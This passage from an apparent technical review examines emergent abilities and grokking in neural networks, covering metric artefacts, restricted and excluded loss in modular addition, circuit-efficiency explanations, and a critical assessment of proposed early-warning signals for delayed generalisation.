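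Their mathematical model is a version of the ten-token example, with model size in place of time. Per-token loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so per-token accuracy is p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), where α is negative. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α), which is the per-token accuracy of a model L^(1/|α|) times smaller. For example, if α is −0.5, a model with 25 billion parameters is as accurate on five-token answers as a model with 1 billion is on single tokens.

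Longer answers therefore move the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. The jump looks new because the low part of the curve, which lay to the left of the plot for single tokens, is now visible. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* derives a similar shift for answers that need several fields to be correct. There too, the scoring rule explains the delay better than it explains the steepness.

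Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. Their plots compare separate networks of different sizes, so they can't show whether any one network changed gradually or suddenly as it trained. A jump that depends on the metric can still matter in practice. Windows on Theory points out that one wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, so users may need every step to be right.

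### Later replies

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because the answer 2724 is one token away from 9724 but wrong by 7,000. They also point to tasks that jump even under metrics with partial credit, including French–English translation scored by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. The BLEU example is weak because, as Schaeffer and colleagues show, BLEU has its own threshold. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it has no four-word sequence to match.

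Du and colleagues have stronger evidence. On two sets of exam questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability assigned to the right answer and with the Brier score, and performance still began to beat chance at a loss of about 2.2. Counting only the top-ranked answer therefore can't explain why performance stayed at chance for so long. However, the curve's slope changes abruptly at that loss, while performance itself doesn't jump.

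The Brier score also began to improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues explain that this wasn't an early sign of the ability. The models were spreading probability more evenly across the options without getting better at finding the right answer. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until the loss reached 2.2.

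Jumps may also come from comparing single training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many networks that differed only in their random seed, with 200 to 250 per size for two synthetic tasks, according to Berti and colleagues. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but a plot with one seed per size could look smooth or sudden, depending on the seeds. The split remained under continuous loss metrics, so the scoring rule had not created it.

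Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of two collections of public models, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, which found no sharp transition with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. That supports the sceptics, although pooling so many models could smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families.

The same argument applies to training time. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that even linear networks on linear tasks can grok, and that the sharp rise in test accuracy can be an artefact of the accuracy measure. Suppose a prediction counts as correct if its error is below some tolerance, errors on test data are always 32 times as large as errors on training data, and both halve every 1,000 steps. Test accuracy then reaches any given level 5,000 steps after training accuracy does, because it takes five halvings to shrink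 an error by a factor of 32, even though both errors fall at the same relative rate.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports a case in which accuracy showed grokking while the training loss tracked the test loss throughout. This can't fully explain Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition run, where the test loss itself stayed flat before it dropped.

A continuous metric doesn't always reveal steady improvement in language models either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed models through pretraining and found that their scores on its tests repeatedly rose and fell as the models switched between ways of responding. This also happened when the score was the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the incorrect one. Scores on ten common datasets were stable over the same period, so general evaluation noise is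 an unlikely cause. Because the test scores repeatedly fell, they can't be an increasing function of a variable that only rises.

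## Restricted and excluded loss in modular addition

Test loss reflects both how strongly a half-trained network has learned the rule and how much its memorised answers interfere. Nanda and colleagues devised restricted loss to track the rule and excluded loss to track the memorisation, which they could do only after working out how the fully trained network adds.

### How the network adds

In their one-layer transformer, four attention heads combine information about the two numbers, and a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the update size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% each epoch.

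The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, which can be pictured with 113 evenly spaced marks. At frequency k, the number a sits k × a marks from the start, so its angle is w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the start, which has the same effect as taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, when the network adds 100 and 20 at frequency 14, 100 is at mark 44 (1,400 leaves a remainder of 44) and 20 is at mark 54. Adding these gives mark 98, which is also the mark for the answer, 7.

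The network carries this out in three steps:

1. The embedding, which holds a vector for each input number, supplies cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), and likewise for b.
2. The attention heads and hidden units multiply these together to get the angle of the sum. If x and y are the angles of a and b, the cosine of x + y equals cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and there is a similar formula for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)) and add up the results for several frequencies to give the logit.

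Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, though it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. The main network's five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the finished network's logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowers the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten hidden-layer directions that carry the five cosines and their matching sines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss from giving every answer equal probability.

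### Filtering the outputs

For each candidate answer, the network's logits form a 113 × 113 table, with one entry for every pair of inputs (a, b). A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The transform loses no information, so we can delete some of the waves and add up the rest to get a new table of logits.

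To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep 21 waves and set all the others to zero. The 21 are a constant and 20 products of a sine or cosine in a with a sine or cosine in b. There are four products for each key frequency, enough to build cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)). Excluded loss is computed by removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else, and it is measured only on the training pairs. It shows how well the network would fit those pairs if it had only its memorised answers. Memorised answers don't help on unseen pairs, so the loss there without the rule would be high throughout training.

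Restricted loss can fall early because the filter removes most of the interference from memorisation and leaves the rule almost unchanged. There is little reason to expect memorised answers to be concentrated in particular waves. If they are spread evenly over all 12,769 waves, the 21 that the filter keeps hold only 0.16% of their variance, so filtering reduces their typical size to about 4% of the original.

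A rise in excluded loss means that the memorised part has become worse at fitting the training pairs. If that part had stayed the same while the rule grew, deleting the rule would leave excluded loss unchanged. Ordinary training loss stays low because the rule compensates. So when excluded loss rises before test accuracy does, the network has already begun to replace memorisation with the rule on the training pairs.

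### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases. They use "circuit" to mean the parts of the network that carry out the rule.

| Metric | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
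| Fourier sparsity | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

Fourier sparsity here is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of the strengths of the frequencies in the network's weights. It is high when a few frequencies account for nearly all the strength. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup.

If we take the phase boundaries as dates, excluded loss began to rise 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. Restricted loss began to fall between those two points, but Nanda and colleagues give no rule for dating its onset, so its exact lead is unclear. Runs with four other seeds went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorising near epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times, so the timing of memorisation did not determine when a run grokked.

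Two other observations make it more likely that the losses measure what they are meant to. Restricted loss stayed high during memorisation, when the network already answered the training pairs correctly, so the filter does not itself turn memorised answers into a rule. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss never rose.

Restricted loss also bends when grokking begins. The bend could come from the way loss depends on the logits, but Nanda and colleagues separately measured the strengths of the five cosines in the logits, and these also have inflection points at the phase boundaries. The circuit itself therefore seems to grow at a different rate once cleanup starts. Restricted loss starts to fall before the jump and continues to fall during it.

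### A toy model of the lead

The following toy model has two components, a circuit and some noise from memorisation. Its numbers are invented, not fitted to any run. On an unseen pair, the circuit puts the right answer's logit a margin G above each of the 112 wrong ones. Memorisation adds independent random noise to every logit, with a standard deviation of σ. If we remove the noise, the loss is

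noiseless loss = ln(1 + 112e^(−G))

This represents restricted loss. In the first four rows of the table, the margin grows while the noise stays the same. In the last two, the margin stays at 10 and the noise shrinks.

| Margin G | Noise σ | Noiseless loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.73 | 10.9 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.12 | 7.0 | 8% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.005 | 2.3 | 48% |
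| 10 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 100% |

When the margin reaches 4, the noiseless loss has fallen by three quarters, but accuracy is only 8%. The largest of 112 noise terms is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 when σ is 4, so accuracy doesn't reach 50% until the margin is about 10. Halving the noise then raises accuracy from 48% to 99% without changing the circuit or the noiseless loss.

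The first four rows reproduce the lead, but they don't look much like grokking. Accuracy climbs slowly and the test loss falls from the beginning, whereas Nanda and colleagues describe a test loss that is flat during circuit formation. Scale may explain some of this difference, since a fall from 10.9 to 7.0 would be hard to see on a logarithmic axis long enough to show a final loss near 10⁻⁷. More noise would also hide the fall better. With σ at 8, a margin of 4 takes the test loss from about 21 to 17 and leaves accuracy at 3%. Even so, a margin that grows steadily against constant noise produces a slow climb in accuracy, so the model produces a jump only with the late fall in noise.

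### What the lead supports

The early fall in restricted loss is good evidence that the circuit forms gradually, over thousands of epochs in which test performance hardly changes, rather than suddenly at the jump. The delay before the jump is consistent with a threshold set by competition between the circuit and memorisation, because memorised answers can still dominate the network's output after the circuit is good enough to solve the task on its own.

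Neither of these explains why the jump is so steep. The way accuracy is scored can't be the whole explanation, because the test loss also drops suddenly. Fourier sparsity and the sum of squared weights, which don't depend on scoring answers, also change fastest during cleanup, so the network's internals do change comparatively quickly at that point. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as gradual amplification followed by the removal of memorisation, "rather than being a sudden shift". Their measurements suggest that the build-up is slow but the removal is fast enough to count as a reorganisation.

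Competition with memorisation can't explain every abrupt change of this kind. Nanda and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks with a constant supply of new examples, such as continuing a sequence that repeats part of itself. The same example almost never appeared twice, so memorising didn't help, and training and test loss coincided. The loss still fell sharply at one point in training. When the researchers limited the sequence task to 512 examples, the sharp fall remained and a gap opened between training and test loss. Limited data therefore seems to explain why generalisation comes so long after memorisation, while some of the abruptness comes from how circuits form.

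Nanda and colleagues speculate that each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts work, so the gradient on each part is weak at first. As one part improves, the others would become more useful, and all of them would grow faster. In the parity network that Barak and colleagues solved, the relevant weights speed up one another's growth in the same way. If this also happens in modular addition, the circuit forms slowly at first and then faster, which would fit the inflection points in the strengths of the cosines.

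### Why memorisation gives way

The toy model assumes that the noise shrinks but doesn't explain why. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the shrinking to weight decay. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once a network fits its training pairs, it can still lower its loss by making the right logits larger, but weight decay penalises the larger weights this requires. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits from weights of the same size, so training strengthens it and weakens less efficient ones.

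On this account, grokking requires that the network have both a general and a memorising solution available, and that the general one be more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one right on every pair and the other right on the training pairs but confidently wrong on the test pairs. Training adjusts only the strength of each table, which is the product of two numbers. The gradient on one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value makes a table slow to learn.

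With all three ingredients, the general table grew little until around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one while the total size of the weights fell. When Varma and colleagues made the general table less efficient, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

Accuracy in this simulation is an extreme case of a thresholded readout. The general table gives the same boost to the right answer on every test pair, and the memorising table gives the same boost to a wrong one. All the test answers therefore become right at the same moment, when the general table's boost overtakes the memorising table's, however slowly the boosts change. In real networks, interference varies between pairs, which spreads the change out. Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check on the three ingredients,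 not as a quantitative model of real training, where both solutions must be learned from scratch.

In Varma and colleagues' account, a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store every additional training example, while a general circuit needs no changes. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued to train it on a dataset well below that size. Its test accuracy fell back to a poor level, which they call ungrokking. Another network, trained on a dataset near the critical size, showed a delayed improvement that stopped at 83% test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking.

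These experiments are stronger evidence for competition than the order of the curves, because they involve changing the balance between the two solutions and observing the result. They also suggest that circuit formation and cleanup are less separate than their names imply. In Varma and colleagues' account, the network moves weight from one solution to the other, so the rule strengthens as memorisation weakens. This matches the rise in excluded loss during circuit formation, thousands of epochs before the cleanup phase. However, Varma and colleagues assume that the general circuit is slower to learn, so they don't explain whether it should form smoothly or abruptly.

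### From addition to permutations

A metric that works on one task might depend on something peculiar to that task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended both losses to a family of related problems. In their main experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network had to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters. They trained the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 epochs.

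The network solves this task with matrices instead of waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Every finite group of rearrangements has a finite number of basic representations. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. The method for addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the basic representations that matter are rotations of the plane, one for each frequency, and the comparison gives 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

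The main network used two representations. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, while the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that distinguish all 120 rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues filtered the hidden layer's activations instead of the logits. The combined matrices for the two representations lie in a 17-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional layer. They kept only this subspace to compute restricted loss and removed it to compute excluded loss.

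The same three phases appeared on a longer timescale. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000 and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. Excluded loss rose during circuit formation, and restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of it. Chughtai and colleagues also tracked the ratio of test loss to restricted loss. Test loss improves only when the circuit has formed and memorisation has gone, whereas the filter used for restricted loss removes memorisation artificially. A high ratio therefore means that circuit formation is ahead of cleanup. The ratio rose during memorisation, varied during cleanup and then fell sharply.

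One result complicates the picture of gradual formation. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000, and Chughtai and colleagues describe each as appearing suddenly, at about the same time in the input and output weights. The network relies almost entirely on the standard representation. Removing it raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009. So the most important part of the circuit appeared abruptly, roughly 37,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Chughtai and colleagues still describe the overall shift from memorising to generalising as smooth. But a long lead is compatible with a sudden internal change, and telling a sudden change from a gradual one requires looking at the shape of the internal curve.

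Restricted loss also depends on where the filter is applied. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, filtering the logits lowered the loss. Chughtai and colleagues instead filtered activations in transformers trained on addition modulo 113, and the average restricted loss at the end of training was 0.02, compared with a test loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. That is still far below the 4.73 given by a uniform distribution over the answers, but the increase over test loss shows that the filter removed something these networks were using, so restricted loss can measure the rule only as accurately as the researcher has described it.

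### Hindsight and prediction

Computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing which frequencies to keep or delete, and Nanda and colleagues read these from the weights of the finished network. The frequencies differ between runs, so someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 would not know which to use. One of the other seeds ended up with 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another with only 40, 44 and 53. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and therefore 3.8 million possible sets of five.

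Only the timing and shape of the decline in restricted loss are informative, because some decline is guaranteed if the account of the finished network is right. The loss starts high because the network is untrained, and it ends low because the researcher chose the frequencies that the final network relies on.

Choosing representations from the end state can also miss mechanisms that the network used for a while and then dropped. Chughtai and colleagues found that some networks with small hidden layers learned the sign representation early and discarded it late in training, apparently to make room for a more useful one. A restricted loss based on the final representations would leave out the contribution of such a temporary mechanism.

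Nanda and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to compute a separate excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies at every checkpoint and take the largest. They report that the resulting plots look broadly similar. This version doesn't require knowing the final frequencies, so in principle someone could use it during training. It still requires knowing that the network will add using waves, which researchers learned by analysing trained networks.

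Even with the right frequencies, the two losses don't predict when the jump will occur, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy model, the timing depends on both the margin and the size of the noise, but a falling restricted loss measures only the margin.

A later attempt at prediction uses the size of the weights instead. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, argue that the delay between memorisation and generalisation is the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights from their size in the memorising solution to their smaller size in the general one. Weight decay removes a constant fraction at each step, so the delay should be proportional to

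(1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

Here γ is the rate of shrinkage per step, and V_mem and V_post are the sums of squared weights at memorisation and after grokking. Doubling γ should halve the delay. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate roughly in line with the formula. In 15 runs on sparse parity, the weights ended up larger than at memorisation, and there was no delay.

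Truong and colleagues also used the formula at the moment of memorisation to forecast the grokking delay, with a mean absolute error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. For a delay of 8,000 steps, that is nearly 2,800 steps. The formula includes the size of the weights after grokking, which the forecast has to estimate because it cannot be measured in advance. This is useful progress on predicting when a network will grok, but the forecast depends on the total size of the weights and does not show which circuit is forming.

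## Other signals that lead grokking, and what their leads show

Computing restricted and excluded loss requires already knowing the network's mechanism. Several newer signals measure general properties of the activations, weights or gradients instead, so researchers can track them during training, even on tasks that nobody has reverse-engineered. Most of these signals change before test accuracy jumps. The papers that propose them variously conclude that the signal precedes the jump, predicts when it will come, or causes it.

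To show that a signal comes before the jump, researchers have to date both changes by fair rules and check for false alarms. To show that it predicts the jump, they have to forecast the jump better with the signal than without it, on runs that weren't used to fit the forecast. To show that it causes the jump, they have to change the signal itself, leaving the rest of training alone as far as possible, and see whether the jump moves.

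### Separation between answer classes

Golwala's class-separation ratio uses the activations of the second-to-last layer on held-out pairs. Pairs with the same answer form a class, and the centre of a class is the average of its activations. The ratio is

(mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre)

Suppose the layer has one unit, whose activations are 0 and 4 for two examples with one answer and 3 and 7 for two examples with another. The centres are 2 and 5, so the squared distance between them is 9. Each example's squared distance from its centre is 4, so the ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. If the activations change to 0 and 2 for the first answer and 5 and 7 for the second, the ratio rises to 25. The examples are held out, so fitting the training pairs does not directly raise the ratio.

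In Golwala's eight main runs, on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio's crossing came an average of 950 steps before accuracy reached 95%, but accuracy had often begun to climb soon after the crossing, or even before it. In three of the five separate runs with accuracy figures, accuracy took 500 to 1,000 steps to climb from about a third to 95%, and that climb made up most of the lead. In another run, accuracy was only 7% shortly after the crossing and took another 1,800 steps to reach 95%, so the ratio can give a real early warning.

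The lead also varied between tasks. In single runs it was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for combining rearrangements of five objects. Golwala suggests that on harder tasks, the representation becomes orderly long before the output layer can use it. However, in the run with the longest lead, the size of the weights also crossed its threshold well before generalisation, although it lagged behind generalisation in all the modular-arithmetic runs. The representation metric crossed its threshold at step 5,400 and the weight size at step 7,600, while the network generalised at step 20,200. Both metrics may have responded to something early in training that had little to do with generalisation.

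### Updates whose order matters

Xu's commutator defect compares where the weights end up after a step on batch A and then batch B with where they end up in the opposite order. It is

(distance between the two end points) / (length of the first step on A × length of the first step on B)

For example, a network might have a single weight, currently 0.5. Batch A's loss is lowest at 0 and batch B's at 1, each gradient equals the distance from the best value, and each step covers a tenth of that distance. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.45 and then 0.505, while the reverse order moves it to 0.55 and then 0.495. The end points differ by 0.01 and each first step has length 0.05, so the defect is 0.01/(0.05 × 0.05), or 4. If both gradients were constant, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. The defect therefore depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient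 changes as the weights move.

On both the command task and the bracket task, the defect crossed its threshold before generalisation in every run where Xu could date both events. The size of the lead depends heavily on the definition of generalisation. When generalisation meant at least 98% accuracy for three evaluations, the defect led by 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps in three bracket runs, an average of about 4,700. In another analysis of the same runs, Xu used the first evaluation with at least 95% accuracy, and the defect still came first, but by 400, 1,200 and 800 steps, an average of 800.

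The defect can also rise without any change in curvature. In the one-weight example, the defect is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for a weight θ between 0 and 1, so it is 4 at θ = 0.5 and about 101 at θ = 0.01, although the curvature is the same everywhere. It rises near zero because batch A's gradient is tiny there, and the defect behaves roughly like curvature divided by gradient size. Training gradients shrink as a network memorises its training pairs. If curvature shrinks more slowly, memorisation alone could push the defect past ten times its baseline, which is one of the two conditions in Xu's onset rule. Curvature often shrinks too, so the effect may be small, but comparing the defect with the gradient size would show how much it matters.

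### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly the activations vary across different directions. A layer with d units has d independent directions of variation. If p_k is the share of the total variance that lies along direction k, then

spectral entropy = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

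The entropy is 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it is all in one direction. In ten networks learning addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. With 128 units, that is like going from an even spread over 44 directions to one over 19.

Truong and colleagues date the collapse to the first drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements, or 1,000 steps. In all ten runs, this drop came before test accuracy reached 99%, by 1,020 steps on average. At the average pace of the whole run, a fall of 0.05 would have taken about 4,000 steps. So the internal metric leads, but it falls comparatively quickly, which fits a reorganisation at least as well as gradual progress.

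The same paper also claims that the entropy crosses a critical threshold of 0.609 before every network generalises. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step. In a replication with five seeds, three networks were still above it when they grokked, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. If the entropy fell steadily up to that point, as Truong and colleagues describe, these three can't have crossed the threshold beforehand.

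### Memorisation leads too

A simple control is to check whether memorisation leads grokking by as much as the proposed signal does. Sivasankar trained 180 small transformers on nine tasks, with 20 seeds per task, and 179 grokked. In all 179, training accuracy reached 99% before test accuracy reached 95%. In every task, memorisation had a longer average lead than Sivasankar's own internal metric. Since high training accuracy doesn't indicate that the general mechanism has formed, a long lead alone doesn't show that a metric detects that mechanism.

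Any metric that changes while the network is fitting its training pairs will lead the jump in the same way. For example, in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) propose predicting grokking from stripes in the pattern of similarities between a network's vectors for the numbers. In their network for addition modulo 53, the stripes first appeared at about epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum, and became clearer by epoch 450, when test accuracy began to rise. The stripes may well reflect the rule, but their lead over grokking can't establish this.

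Networks that memorise but never generalise provide a stricter test. Xu reports no false positives because none of six networks trained without weight decay grokked, but the relevant count is how many of those networks had a defect that crossed the threshold. Xu also notes that in earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that didn't grok. That would satisfy the onset rule's requirement of tenfold growth, though not necessarily its other requirement, a minimum value of 20. Spectral entropy has a clearer false alarm. Truong and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network on a similar task, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

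Removing weight decay or changing the architecture alters much more than whether the network generalises. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) prevented grokking by changing only which pairs are in the training set. They trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97 but always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. About half the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set under an ordinary random split, but none do under this one. Validation accuracy stayed low across ten seeds.

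Tian and colleagues used these networks to test two signals that other researchers had linked to grokking. The training loss still spiked repeatedly, and some frequencies in the weights still stood out from the rest, although much less clearly than after grokking. Both signals would therefore have falsely indicated progress. Researchers could test the class-separation ratio, commutator defect and spectral entropy in the same way, because the architecture, optimiser and number of training pairs stay the same.

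How much these false alarms matter depends on what the signal is meant to do. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* presents its signal as a way to find the part of training where a transition happens, and explicitly not as a measure of a particular mechanism. A useful lead with few false alarms would be enough for that purpose.

### A lead in one basis and a lag in another

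Sivasankar also used a comparison that memorisation can't affect, which was to read the same activations in several ways. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer. This gives a profile with one number per answer, whose strongest frequency a Fourier transform can find. The agreement score depends on how many units share the most common strongest frequency:

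score = (largest share of units − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

R is the number of frequencies, so the score is zero if the largest share is no more than 1/R, which is an even split. For multiplication modulo 97, R is 48, so with 512 hidden units a score of 0.50 means about 261 of them have the same strongest frequency.

Finding frequencies requires putting the answers in some order, which is part of choosing what researchers call the basis. Sivasankar read each profile in the powers order (also called discrete-logarithm order), which turns multiplication into addition, in the natural order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in 20 random orders, whose scores were averaged. The network, activations, scoring formula and threshold of 0.50 were the same each time. In all 60 networks, trained at three moduli, the powers-order score crossed the threshold before the other two. When the crossing had to hold for 500 steps,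 the powers-order score came first in 59 networks.

The table compares each reading with grokking under the 500-step rule. It shows how many runs the reading led in, out of those in which it held its threshold, and the average lead in steps.

| Modulus | Powers order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 (1,960) | 1 of 18 (−2,311) | 2 of 17 (−2,929) |
| 97 | 17 of 19 (1,237) | 1 of 11 (−1,327) | 0 of 7 (−1,143) |
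| 113 | 13 of 20 (405) | 0 of 18 (−2,306) | 0 of 17 (−2,300) |

A researcher using the natural order would have concluded that the hidden units organise only after the network generalises. In the powers order, the same profiles at the first two moduli usually show organisation during the plateau between memorisation and generalisation. A lag can therefore come from measuring in an unsuitable basis. Measurements in the wrong orders can still detect the structure, but mainly late, when most units have nearly identical profiles.

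Scoring details can have a similar effect. A real wave splits into two components of equal strength. An earlier draft by Sivasankar ranked these components separately, so rounding errors decided which component each unit counted towards. On one task, the score led grokking in only 6 of 20 runs. Merging the two components raised this to 17, although the count was only 10 under the 500-step rule.

The class-separation ratio and spectral entropy don't depend on the choice of basis, because rotating the space of activations changes neither the distances between examples nor the variance shares. However, they can't show which structure has formed. The agreement score can be low even when a structure has formed, because averaging over inputs can cancel out a unit's activity. A high score also doesn't prove that the structure contributes much to accuracy. In one earlier run on modular addition,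 removing the layer that Sivasankar measures lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with at least 88 for every other component.

### Forecasting the jump

A signal can precede grokking in every run and still be of little use for predicting when grokking will happen. Sivasankar checked this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks that organise first also grok first, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Pooled over the nine tasks, it was only 0.18. In eight of the nine, the gap between organisation and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the step at which grokking happened. At modulus 97, for example, the standard deviation was 1,110 steps for the gap and 549 for the grokking step. Adding the average gap to the step at which the signal appeared would therefore have given a worse forecast than simply using the average grokking step.

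Golwala's ratio does better on this test. Across the eight main runs, the step at which grokking occurred had a standard deviation of about 470 steps, while the gap between the ratio crossing its threshold and grokking had a standard deviation of 250. In the five runs with accuracy figures, the improvement was smaller, from about 720 steps to 600. The ratio may do better partly because accuracy had already started to climb when the ratio crossed its threshold.

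Xu's evidence for prediction is a power law. For 11 runs on the command task, Xu finds

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

On logarithmic scales, this fit accounts for 99% of the variation in the lead. For the bracket task, the exponent is 1.13 and the fit accounts for 91%. Xu concludes from the exponents that slower runs give proportionally more warning.

But the lead is the grokking step minus the onset step, so the grokking step is on both sides of the formula. If the defect had crossed its threshold at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, fitting the same kind of law to the resulting leads would give an exponent of 1.21 and account for 98.5% of the variation. A signal that carried no information about the individual run would therefore have produced almost the same result. The law fitted to the actual leads also fails for runs that grok after about step 39,000, because it gives a lead longer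 than the time to grokking, which would put the onset before the start of training. Xu's slowest run on this task grokked at step 115,000, and the law gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps.

Comparing runs with the same learning rate is more informative. In one set of three bracket runs, the defect crossed its threshold at step 200 every time, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In another set, it crossed at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the networks grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively, so the runs that crossed earlier grokked later. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but these results give little reason to think an early onset predicts early generalisation.

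Truong and colleagues predict the remaining time from how far the spectral entropy is above 0.609. They fit the formula on all but one run and test it on the run left out. The average error is 3.2%, but this is the error just before grokking, when predicting that it will happen at the next checkpoint would do better. Across all the earlier checkpoints, the formula's errors have a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps. Judging by the confidence interval they report for the mean, the step at which grokking occurred varied between seeds by about 4,000 steps, so a forecast based on the average might not be much worse. They compared entropy with six other predictors, but not with the number of steps already completed, which is the obvious baseline because the remaining time shrinks by one with every step.

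### What an intervention changes

Golwala changed the learning rate or weight decay when the class-separation ratio crossed its threshold, and describes the experiment as "bidirectional control" over the transition. Each condition had three seeds. The unaltered networks grokked at step 5,567 on average. Multiplying the learning rate by five brought this forward to step 4,900, and tripling weight decay brought it forward to step 5,000. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to step 16,267. With the learning rate cut to a tenth, only one of the three networks grokked within 20,000 steps.

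The ratio only determines when the learning rate and weight decay change, and the experiment doesn't set the ratio directly. A timer that triggered the same changes at the same steps would have produced identical training. The experiment therefore shows that changing these settings at the crossing still affects when the network groks, but it can't show that the ratio itself has an effect, even if the changes also alter the ratio.

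The size of the delay has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the ratio. The unaltered networks took an average of 900 steps to get from the crossing to 95% accuracy, compared with 11,600 after the cut in weight decay, about 13 times as long. If the remaining delay depends on how quickly weight decay shrinks the memorising solution, a tenfold cut should make it roughly ten times as long. However, Golwala says the original settings returned after 500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of more than 10,000.

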